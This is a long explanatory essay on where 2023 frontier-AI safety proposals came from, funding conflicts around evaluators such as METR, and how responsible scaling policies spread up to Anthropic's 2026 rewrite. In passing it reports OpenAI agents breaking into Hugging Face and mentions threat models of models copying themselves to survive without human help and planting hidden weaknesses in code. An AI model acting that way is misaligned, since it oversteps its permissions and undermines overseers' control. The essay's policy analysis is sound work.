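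Confidence in a joint origin should be low, because only two months separate these documents from the May paper and an unpublished test could easily be older. Developers also had a reason to keep early results private. Shevlane and colleagues warn that publishing them could help people who want to build weapons or commit cyberattacks, and that sharing them with competitors could encourage a race. A developer that found something alarming in 2021 might well have said nothing, so the published record probably understates what companies did first, although outsiders can't tell by how much.

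When the May 2023 paper appeared, the idea already had wide support among specialists. GovAI published a survey that month in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that the leading companies should assess risks before releasing a model and test it for dangerous capabilities. The survey is weak evidence of where the idea came from, since people can agree with a proposal without having thought of it themselves.

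### Scrutiny by outside experts

Independent scrutiny has precedents in finance and construction. Anderljung and colleagues note that regulations in these industries require companies to open themselves to external auditors, who must sign off on large projects. They cite a history of the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934.

In AI, academics were auditing companies' products uninvited. In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published *Actionable Auditing*, which examined what happened after researchers publicly named companies whose face-analysis products performed worse for some groups of people. A year later Raji and colleagues who mostly worked at Google wrote *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which was about audits inside a company. Shevlane and colleagues cite it when they suggest a safety evaluation team that reports directly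 to the company's leaders.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* followed in April 2020 and was a much larger joint project, with 59 authors. Brundage was again the first author, but by then he had moved from Oxford to OpenAI. The second author, Shahar Avin, was at Cambridge. Anderljung and colleagues cite the paper for third-party audits and for bringing in outside red-teamers. Shevlane and colleagues cite it for incident reporting, in which developers tell each other or a regulator about worrying results. The paper contributed to these ideas by combining audits, red-teaming and incident reporting in one programme for AI developers.

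Outsiders continued to write most of the literature on audits. Anderljung and colleagues cite seven works on audits, published between 2019 and 2023, and only *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* has a first author who worked at a developer. Another, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji and three co-authors, is about designing a system of third-party audits for AI.

Meanwhile, companies were starting to allow external scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues cite examples from two leading developers: OpenAI's July 2022 account of the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2, Anthropic's red-teaming paper, and the GPT-4 system card.

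An idea proposed by a company author can have originated outside the company. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to give external researchers access to their models, probably through an interface that lets the researchers use a model without receiving a copy of it. Their sources for this include Toby Shevlane's own article, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, which GovAI published on its website in January 2022. By May 2023 he was at Google DeepMind, so it is correct to count him as a company author, but that doesn't show that the proposal for controlled access began at the company.

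The 2023 papers mostly added practical conditions. Anderljung and colleagues wanted auditors and red-teamers to have experience with the most advanced models, enough access to test them under realistic conditions, and adequate money and time. They also wanted the results to reach the public or a regulator, and a quick way for outsiders to check later changes to a model. They warned that a shallow audit could create false confidence. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a minimum period for testing before release. They also suggested that a risky training run might eventually need approval from an auditor or a regulator.

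Outside scrutiny of AI began outside the AI companies. This is the firmest of the three results, because the early audits are public and dated, and the people who did them worked at universities. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is the earliest source traced here for the narrower practice of a developer inviting experts to attack an unreleased model, which gives that practice a joint origin. Confidence in this second result is only moderate, because a company could have hired outside testers under a confidentiality agreement before 2020 and never mentioned it.

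### Workshops, drafts and repeat authors

Publication dates can also give the wrong order of events. In February 2023, a month before the GPT-4 system card came out, testing for dangerous capabilities was the subject of two private events, an online discussion of the May paper's topic and the workshop that Jade Leung of OpenAI helped to organise. Another of the workshop's three organisers, Steven Adler, had co-written an OpenAI post on the safety and misuse of language models the year before. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants as a group, without naming them or saying what anyone suggested. An outside researcher could have proposed a test at the workshop and then read about it in a company document in March, or the reverse could have happened.

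Drafts create a similar problem. Shevlane and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript on international technology races by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager. Trager also co-wrote the July paper. That citation shows that the draft was circulating, but people who read a colleague's draft or hear an idea in a shared office often have nothing to cite.

The signatories' histories suggest that many of the ideas travelled this way. Of the 38 people who signed at least one of the 2023 papers, 12 had signed *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* or both. Avin, Brundage, Clark and Allan Dafoe had signed both. Five others who had worked on one or both of the earlier reports (Rebecca Crootof, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry, Paul Scharre and Helen Toner) gave feedback on the July paper. These people had been discussing misuse, audits and red-teaming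 for up to five years, and some changed employers during that time. Brundage signed the 2018 report as an Oxford researcher and the 2020 and 2023 papers as an OpenAI employee. If he had an idea in 2018 and published it in 2020, someone who traced it to its first appearance would credit it to a company.

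## Who paid for the outside research

Philanthropists paid for much of the time that outside researchers spent on these ideas. Some of those philanthropists had invested in AI companies or were close to the people running them, so an author who listed a think tank in 2023 could still have a financial connection to a developer. Arguments about this tend to mix up four kinds of connection:

- A developer pays an outside group or gives it something of value.
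- A group's funder owns shares in a developer.
- People at the funder are friends with, related to or married to people at a developer.
- Two groups have the same funder.

Direct payment by a developer is the most worrying, because a developer that dislikes the results can stop paying. A funder that owns shares in a developer gains when the developer does well, but the developer doesn't control the funder's grants. Personal ties can affect whom a funder trusts even if no money changes hands. A shared funder may help explain why two groups agree, but it is the weakest evidence of influence because it gives neither group power over the other.

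### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommends grants for donors to make. The largest donor has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy received no shares, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit. It said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. The critics discussed below worry about developers influencing outside groups, but in this case an outside funder paid for a say in how a developer behaved.

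The announcement also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano signed the May 2023 paper as an outside researcher. A forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, lists some of the same ties and adds that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

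Open Philanthropy also funded outside groups whose staff signed the 2023 papers. It gave GovAI about $2.5 million in late 2021 and the Alignment Research Center about $1.5 million in two grants in 2022. The grants to the Alignment Research Center matter for the later argument about METR, which was then part of the center. Grants like these usually pay for salaries and rent, so we can rarely connect one with a particular paper, let alone a recommendation.

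Two people at Open Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders, also gave feedback on a draft of the July paper. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy and was married to Anthropic's president, and Luke Muehlhauser led its grantmaking on AI governance. Nobody has published their comments, but feedback from someone who helps decide on grants is hard to ignore. Such feedback is a more plausible way for a funder to influence a paper than the grant itself.

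Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, had no author on either 2023 paper, but it publishes a detailed account of its income. Its *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving (including those under its earlier name), from $1.96 million in June 2022 to $22.7 million in October 2026. They total $47.8 million, about 96% of all donations for which the page gives an amount. Few outside groups publish enough to calculate this share, which is the most useful figure for judging how much a group depends on one donor. Losing a donor that large would probably close the organisation or shrink it drastically.

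Epoch AI also does paid work for developers. It lists several projects for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, but doesn't say how much it was paid. For OpenAI it developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. It also has a funder whose main donor owns Anthropic shares. Epoch AI says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and that when choosing partners it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

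### Donors who had invested in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He has also been the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to groups working on AI risk. Shahar Avin, who signed both 2023 papers, worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn helped found in 2012.

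Epoch AI reports receiving $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and a total of $646,000 from the fund in May and October 2026. He has therefore backed both a developer and outside groups that study developers.

It's less clear how this affected the research. Tallinn signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have applied to Anthropic too. An investor who cared only about Anthropic's value would want weak rules, or perhaps strict ones that hurt its competitors more. Tallinn's shares gave him a financial interest in the company's success, but we can't infer much from them about what he wanted from the organisations he funded.

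Moskovitz invested in the same round, as did Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Five years later, critics of METR focused on Moskovitz's stake.

### The September 2026 dispute over METR

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Two days later, Bass (2026), a Substack writer, published a long post on X arguing that METR could not do this job because its funding depended on Anthropic's success. The post had nearly 5 million views when the news site Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos said it had not evaluated whether the claims were true.

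Bass alleged that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures Foundation. He said their value had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He argued that the foundation funds nearly the whole network of organisations around METR, and that METR therefore cannot risk damaging Anthropic. He concluded that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. He also accused the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, of using the same money to promote fear of AI.

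Some of this is correct. Moskovitz confirmed the shareholding, saying "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." His answer addresses the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but not Bass's main point that a foundation with more valuable shares can make larger grants.

The $7.7 billion figure looks like a maximum, though Bass presented it as a minimum. Protos reports that Forbes valued the donated stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake is worth $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round.

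The claim that Anthropic shares make up most of the portfolio is also doubtful. Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing reports assets of $10.1 billion. It groups private investments into general categories and doesn't name Anthropic. Even if the $10.1 billion left out the Anthropic shares entirely, adding them at their maximum value would bring the total to $17.8 billion, of which Anthropic would be 43%. The shares could be more than half only if the foundation's other assets had shrunk considerably since the filing. Still, 43% would be a very large bet on one company, and the worry would remain if the share were somewhat smaller.

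The weakest part of Bass's case is the connection between the foundation and METR. METR names more than a dozen supporters, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. METR could still be getting some of their money, because the list ends with "many others" and includes funds that pool money from several donors, such as Longview Philanthropy's. According to Protos, METR also announced $71 million of new commitments over six months, which Protos doubled to get an "annualized" $142 million. That assumes METR will raise as much in the next six months, and neither figure shows how much came from any one donor.

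Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. The correction is fair, since Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are legally separate. But Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner and pays for many of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends, so legal ownership of the shares matters less than Berger's answer suggests. Protos also reports an objection from a commenter, who noted that Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei. The commenter added that any Coefficient Giving board member who was a large METR donor would have an obvious conflict.

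METR says it does not take money from AI companies, which contradicts the claim about Anthropic's payroll. On its *Why donate?* page, METR also rules out gifts made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Protos quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy, in which METR says it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence of such a payment.

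METR's own website shows connections to Anthropic's investors that are better documented than the one Bass alleged. Its list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder invested in Anthropic, and funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. It also includes individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. These connections aren't all equally close, since the shares held by a foundation's backer don't belong to the foundation, and the Jane Street gifts came from employees rather than the firm.

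Protos found that Coefficient Giving had made two awards to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but denies that donors control its reporting. Three days after Bass's post, the Washington Examiner published similar criticism in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

### Whether a funder's shares could affect METR's findings

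A donor's Anthropic shares could lead METR's staff to soften a report only if they believed that a harsh one could noticeably reduce Anthropic's value and that this would cost METR money, either because the donor had less to give or because the donor was angry. This seems unlikely for an organisation with many donors, and more likely if one or two provide most of the budget. METR names its donors but, unlike Epoch AI, doesn't list amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends on one or two of them.

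A more careful version of the criticism doesn't assume that anyone behaves badly. If most groups that study AI risk depend on wealth that came from Anthropic, they may gradually lose the ability to say that Anthropic should stop, even if nobody has yet wanted to say it. Drug research has the same problem when a manufacturer pays for the institute that tests its products, even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest. The comparison is imperfect because the manufacturer can stop funding the institute, whereas Anthropic cannot tell a foundation to stop funding METR.

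The same shares could also push findings in the opposite direction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If a stake in Anthropic biased Redwood's work, Redwood would probably be too hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival.

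More outside research may soon depend on this kind of money. Smith (2026) interviewed Berger for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. According to The Next Web's summary, Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If he is right, groups that refuse every donor with a stake in a developer will have fewer and fewer donors to choose from.

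### Friends, free access and permission to publish

Some of METR's critics focused less on Moskovitz. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR had added that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some staff from those companies. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

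This criticism is stronger than Bass's because the facts come from METR and nobody disputes them. But accountancy may not be the right standard, because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked at developers or have friends who work there. An evaluator that excluded all of them would be very independent but might miss a lot.

METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also explained that METR competes with AI companies for staff and that its recruiting depends partly on fundraising, especially as company pay rises. AI companies therefore affect how much money METR needs, even though they don't donate to it.

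AI developers give METR free use of their models. METR describes the free tokens (the units of text by which developers measure and charge for a model's use) as significant, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This is a direct contribution, although not in cash, and is easier to withdraw than a foundation's grant. A complaint about METR's independence could reasonably have started with this free access.

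A developer can also set the conditions under which an evaluator works. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but says it changed none of its conclusions. Readers can't check that claim without the earlier draft, but the disclosure is still much more informative than a list of donors, because it describes what the company could do to this text and what it did.

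That review came out on 20 October 2026 but followed terms that predated a new agreement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic had announced five days earlier that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question, and it withholds some material, including customer data and its models' architecture.

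Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The dispute over METR's money may have contributed to this, but Reuters doesn't say so. The new terms leave Anthropic free to choose its evaluators, and some still need its approval to publish, including SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

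### OpenAI and the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

Most of the financial links described so far were at least partly public before anyone complained about them. In April 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported on one that a company had kept secret from its allies.

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition campaigned for a California bill that would require AI companies to verify users' ages and add safeguards for those under 18. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had agreed on the proposal after promoting rival ballot initiatives the year before. OpenAI supported the bill openly, but people did not know it was paying for the coalition, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI*.

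The coalition did not mention OpenAI in its messages asking child safety groups for support or in the marketing on its website. Some groups signed up without realising they were aligning themselves with the company. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard did not name, called the discovery "a very grimy feeling". The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. The amount isn't known, although the Wall Street Journal had reported in January that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo before publication.

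This direct payment is a much clearer conflict of interest than METR's. OpenAI would have to follow the law the coalition was promoting, and the groups the coalition approached would have wanted to know who was behind the request. Gizmodo also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is involved with a company that sells age verification, but offered no evidence that this was why OpenAI backed the bill.

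The concealment harmed the groups' ability to judge the bill for themselves. A child safety group that sees OpenAI's name on a bill about OpenAI's products will probably read the details more carefully, or ask somebody else to. The concealment doesn't show that the bill was bad or that OpenAI weakened it. Common Sense Media had a part in the proposal and presumably accepted the result.

OpenAI had demanded this kind of openness from others. It subpoenaed several small nonprofits that opposed its plan to become more of a conventional business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to know whether the nonprofits' backers held shares in competitors. The groups denied ties to Elon Musk or Meta.

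OpenAI suspected that Musk was secretly backing a group called CANI, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street's old name and that Musk knew nothing about it.

### Conflict-of-interest policies compared

METR's rules are strict about money from developers and fairly open about everything else. METR says it tries to reduce its conflicts of interest and, when it assesses a company, discloses any that remain. The policy had some effect, since Gyges took his best evidence from one of those disclosures.

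Epoch AI permits many more financial ties to industry and publishes much more about them. It accepts contracts from developers and says it will disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It also invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that these investments will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as financial planning, but it means Epoch AI profits when the industry it measures does well.

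*Editorial standards and ethics*, published by the AI news organisation Transformer, bars staff from owning individual stocks in companies they cover, or any AI-related fund. It would therefore prohibit investments that Epoch AI makes openly. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly and must disclose the relationship in articles about its competitors or the wider industry. The rules do not cover friendships, so Transformer would not mention social ties of the kind METR has disclosed.

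Coefficient Giving also requires everyone who investigates or recommends a grant to disclose certain close relationships, because these people are often closely tied to the groups that apply. An earlier version of this policy, from Open Philanthropy, gave the example of a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. In 2023, Karnofsky's wife helped run a company that grantees were testing and proposing rules for, which is a less direct conflict but could affect far more grants.

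These policies also don't handle shared beliefs well. Many of the funders, evaluators and company founders in this history had long agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some had been friends before much money was involved. CHIRON's *“Soft” Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a guide from a project on research ethics, notes that some writers count strong personal beliefs as a conflict, while social scientists often doubt that researchers can or should be neutral. A reader who looks only at money will miss a common reason for these groups to agree, though it would be absurd to require a disclosure from everyone who thinks AI is dangerous.

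### What disclosure can show about content

A funding disclosure can show who gave money, when and how much. Critics can check it, and it makes a hidden payment like OpenAI's more embarrassing when someone finds it. It can't show whether the recipient would have written something different without the money. To judge that, a reader would need to see the drafts, the funder's comments and any contract that let the funder change or block the text. Even those wouldn't show whether a researcher left out a recommendation because a funder might dislike it.

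Funders can also affect a field just by choosing what to support. Suppose a foundation likes licensing for frontier models and finds a think tank that already recommends it. The foundation pays for five more researchers and never asks anyone to change a word. Every author can truthfully say the funder had no influence on their conclusions, but the public will hear much more about licensing.

There is some evidence of this kind of selection. In a forum comment from before the name change, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and to considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. The update implies that the foundation had been more restrictive. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* didn't object to donors having preferences, but argued that such an important funder should be very open about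 what it won't support, because people considering a career in a neglected area need to know whether "the 800-pound gorilla funder will be closed to them". Funding disclosures don't show this selection, because research that nobody funds produces no paper.

If Open Philanthropy influenced the 2023 papers, it more plausibly did so by choosing whom to fund than by telling them what to write. Its money can't explain where the idea of approving dangerous AI systems in advance came from, because Scherer had described it in 2016 while working at a private law firm. But the money could pay people to work on such ideas full time, so that GovAI had staff ready to write about licensing when Congress began to ask about it in the spring of 2023.

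## Which proposals became company policy and law

Companies and lawmakers adopted the 2023 papers' proposals that developers test their models, decide in advance how to respond to the results, and tell the public or a regulator. They did not adopt the proposal to require developers to get a government's permission first. They adopted weaker versions of several other proposals, including outside scrutiny and pausing.

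### What the two papers proposed

In the May 2023 paper, Shevlane and colleagues focused on what a developer should do before, during and after training a model. Before a big training run, the developer should test smaller models and try to predict what the new one will be able to do. It should then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, it should delay or pause training, then change its methods or settle for a weaker model. The paper's more practical advice included having other useful work ready for computers left idle by a pause, and not promising investors a release date for a particular model.

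They wanted testing to continue after release, because users discover abilities that the developer missed. Even a model that only the company's own engineers use might need testing before they use it, since it could insert hidden weaknesses into their code. They also told developers to "craft internal policies" for running the tests, reporting the results and responding to them. The paper doesn't include a draft policy, but the phrase fairly describes what Anthropic published four months later.

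Anderljung and colleagues wrote the July paper mainly for governments. They proposed four safety standards to start with:

- Assess a model's risks by testing it for dangerous capabilities and checking how reliably people can control it.
- Bring in outside experts to examine it.
- Follow set rules about whether and how to release it, depending on the assessed risk.
- Keep monitoring it after release, and repeat the assessment when new information comes in.

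They illustrated the third standard with four imaginary AI systems. A chatbot that knows some school biology would need no special restrictions. An assistant that can digest the scientific literature as well as a person, but produces no new insights, might need careful monitoring for a year or so. If a model could help create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them, the developer could release it only with strong safeguards, such as checks on who the users are. A model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and the developer should consider deleting it.

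Besides registration and reports, Anderljung and colleagues suggested audits and whistleblower protection to give regulators the information they would need. They wanted licensing only for the highest risks and only if other approaches looked inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome. A legislature that passes a law without licences is therefore not necessarily rejecting their advice.

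### What companies and lawmakers adopted

The company column in the table below comes mostly from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the 12 policies that developers had published by December of that year. The law column covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which explains what the EU AI Act requires of the most capable models. This column relies partly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

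| Proposal in 2023 | Company policies | Laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 set capability thresholds | Developers must assess dangerous capabilities | Adopted |
| Outside scrutiny | All 12 mention oversight, but a company's own board can provide it | Developers must publish their frameworks, often with redactions | Weakened |
| Release rules tied to risk | All 12 describe safeguards, and 9 say when the company would hold back a release | Developers must reduce catastrophic risks, but largely set their own thresholds | Adopted, with developers choosing the details |
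| Pausing training | 8 of 12, including Anthropic until February 2026 | Left mostly to the developer's own framework | Weakened |
| Monitoring after release | 9 of 12 say when or how often they test | Developers must report incidents | Adopted in part |
| Registration and reporting | Companies publish policies and some results | Quarterly risk reports in California, registration in New York | Adopted in part |
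| Whistleblower protection | Anthropic has an anonymous channel for staff | California and the EU, but not New York | Adopted in part |
| Licences | Not something a company can give itself | None | Dropped |

Each law emphasises something slightly different:

- **California SB 53:** large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
- **New York RAISE Act:** developers must register from November 2026 and, once the law takes effect in January 2027, report incidents within 72 hours.
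- **EU AI Act:** under the code of practice, developers define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached.

Some of these proposals were only partly adopted. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses, so a company could set them very high, publish them and rarely have to do anything. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted academics, ethicists and consumer representatives to help write the standards that would eventually become law. Lawmakers mostly kept the proposal's format, a published document with thresholds and safeguards, and let developers decide what those would be.

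The counts of company policies have a similar weakness, because they record whether a policy contains something but not how demanding it is. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies emphasise the risks of particular uses and don't focus only on catastrophes. Cohere's covers risks such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which matter but are much less severe than pandemic pathogens. Amazon and xAI set conditions for holding back a release but none for stopping development, the more radical of the two ideas in the May paper.

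### Who drafted the first responsible scaling policy

The relevant documents of 2023 appeared in this order:

- **May:** Shevlane and colleagues recommend internal policies for responding to test results.
- **July:** Anderljung and colleagues propose release rules tied to risk. Later that month, Anthropic and other companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **19 September:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
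- **26 September:** METR, still called ARC Evals, publishes a general description of such policies.
- **1 November:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains the policy to governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit.

Both METR and Anthropic say that METR was not generalising from Anthropic's example, although the dates alone suggest it was. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. It thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and said it had also consulted them on its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) told the assembled governments that the Alignment Research Center had "initially suggested" these policies.

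The basic idea probably came from Christiano and ARC Evals, as Anthropic said. Anthropic had a reason to share the credit, since a safety policy looks more trustworthy if independent experts helped design it. But METR gives the same account. Anthropic also wanted to look like a pioneer, and naming someone else as the source made that harder.

Anthropic still did most of the writing. Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and had written several drafts from scratch, while one of his co-founders had spent half their time on it. Together, two of the company's most senior people put in the equivalent of about two months of full-time work. If the three months ended when the policy came out, the work began around mid-June, between the May and July papers.

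Comparing the texts also helps separate the contributions. Anthropic's policy addresses each of the five parts in METR's description. It names dangerous capabilities, lists security and release measures, sets out how to test, commits the company to pausing, and describes how the company will show that it is complying.

Amodei himself proposed the system of AI Safety Levels, basing it loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program, and level 2 was for the models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving on its own. Anthropic couldn't sensibly write rules for models nobody had built, so it promised to define each new level before it trained models at the level below. METR's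 general description doesn't include a scheme like this.

By December 2025, METR was claiming more credit than it had in 2023, writing that it had "initially introduced" the concept. That claim is defensible if the concept is the full five-part policy, but harder to defend if it is a company policy for responding to dangerous test results, which Shevlane and colleagues had recommended in May 2023. Christiano also co-authored that paper, so he may have been the source of both ideas.

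### How the policies spread

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic has said that both companies followed "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI but loose for Google DeepMind, whose framework came eight months after Anthropic's own policy.

Governments then got involved at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test their models for severe risks and reduce any they found. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later.

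By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy, nine of them after the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that still hadn't, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that weren't really frontier safety policies. IBM's summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's was a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

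This timing makes it hard to give Anthropic most of the credit for the later policies. A company that had promised governments it would manage severe risks had a good reason to write a safety policy, whatever it thought of Anthropic. It could also work from the UK government's list of what such a policy might contain. The government had said that publishing the policies would make companies more transparent and help them share good practice. Anthropic's example probably made the task easier, since Williams and Freund say many companies modelled their frameworks on it.

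Most of the policies cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They also tend to measure danger by how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Anthropic's first policy compared a model with search engines and textbooks, and OpenAI's current one compares it with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had used this approach for GPT-4 before the joint July paper recommended it, and several companies later included it in their policies.

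Some of the differences also seem to come from inside the companies. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy had in December 2025. Google DeepMind's researchers were already working on tests of manipulation in May 2023, which may explain the threshold.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic used to treat pausing as central to its policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, the company said that perhaps the policy's most notable aspect was its commitment to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements.

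These policies allowed exceptions from the start. When METR described them in September 2023, it suggested that a developer might continue if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had run out of other ways to prevent them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first exception was narrower and applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

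In this respect, Anthropic started out stricter than the outsiders had suggested and loosened its policy later. This doesn't fit a simple account in which a company weakens outsiders' strong proposals before publishing its policy.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- **The evidence was too ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
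- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness.
- **The hardest protections might be impossible for one company.** An example was keeping a model's weights safe from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic gave journalists a blunter explanation. Firstpost reported that the company had cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

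The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pause. Williams and Freund thought this could give a misleading picture of the risk. It's a good argument against relying on a developer to decide when its own pause begins, but it isn't obviously an argument against pausing. Having someone else decide would also reduce the problem, and is closer to what Shevlane and colleagues had in mind when they suggested that risky training runs might eventually need outside approval.

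The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections by itself. Stronger security against state hackers, which it had committed to for more capable models, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also raised the first threshold for automating AI research. The old threshold was a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, at which point the company would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

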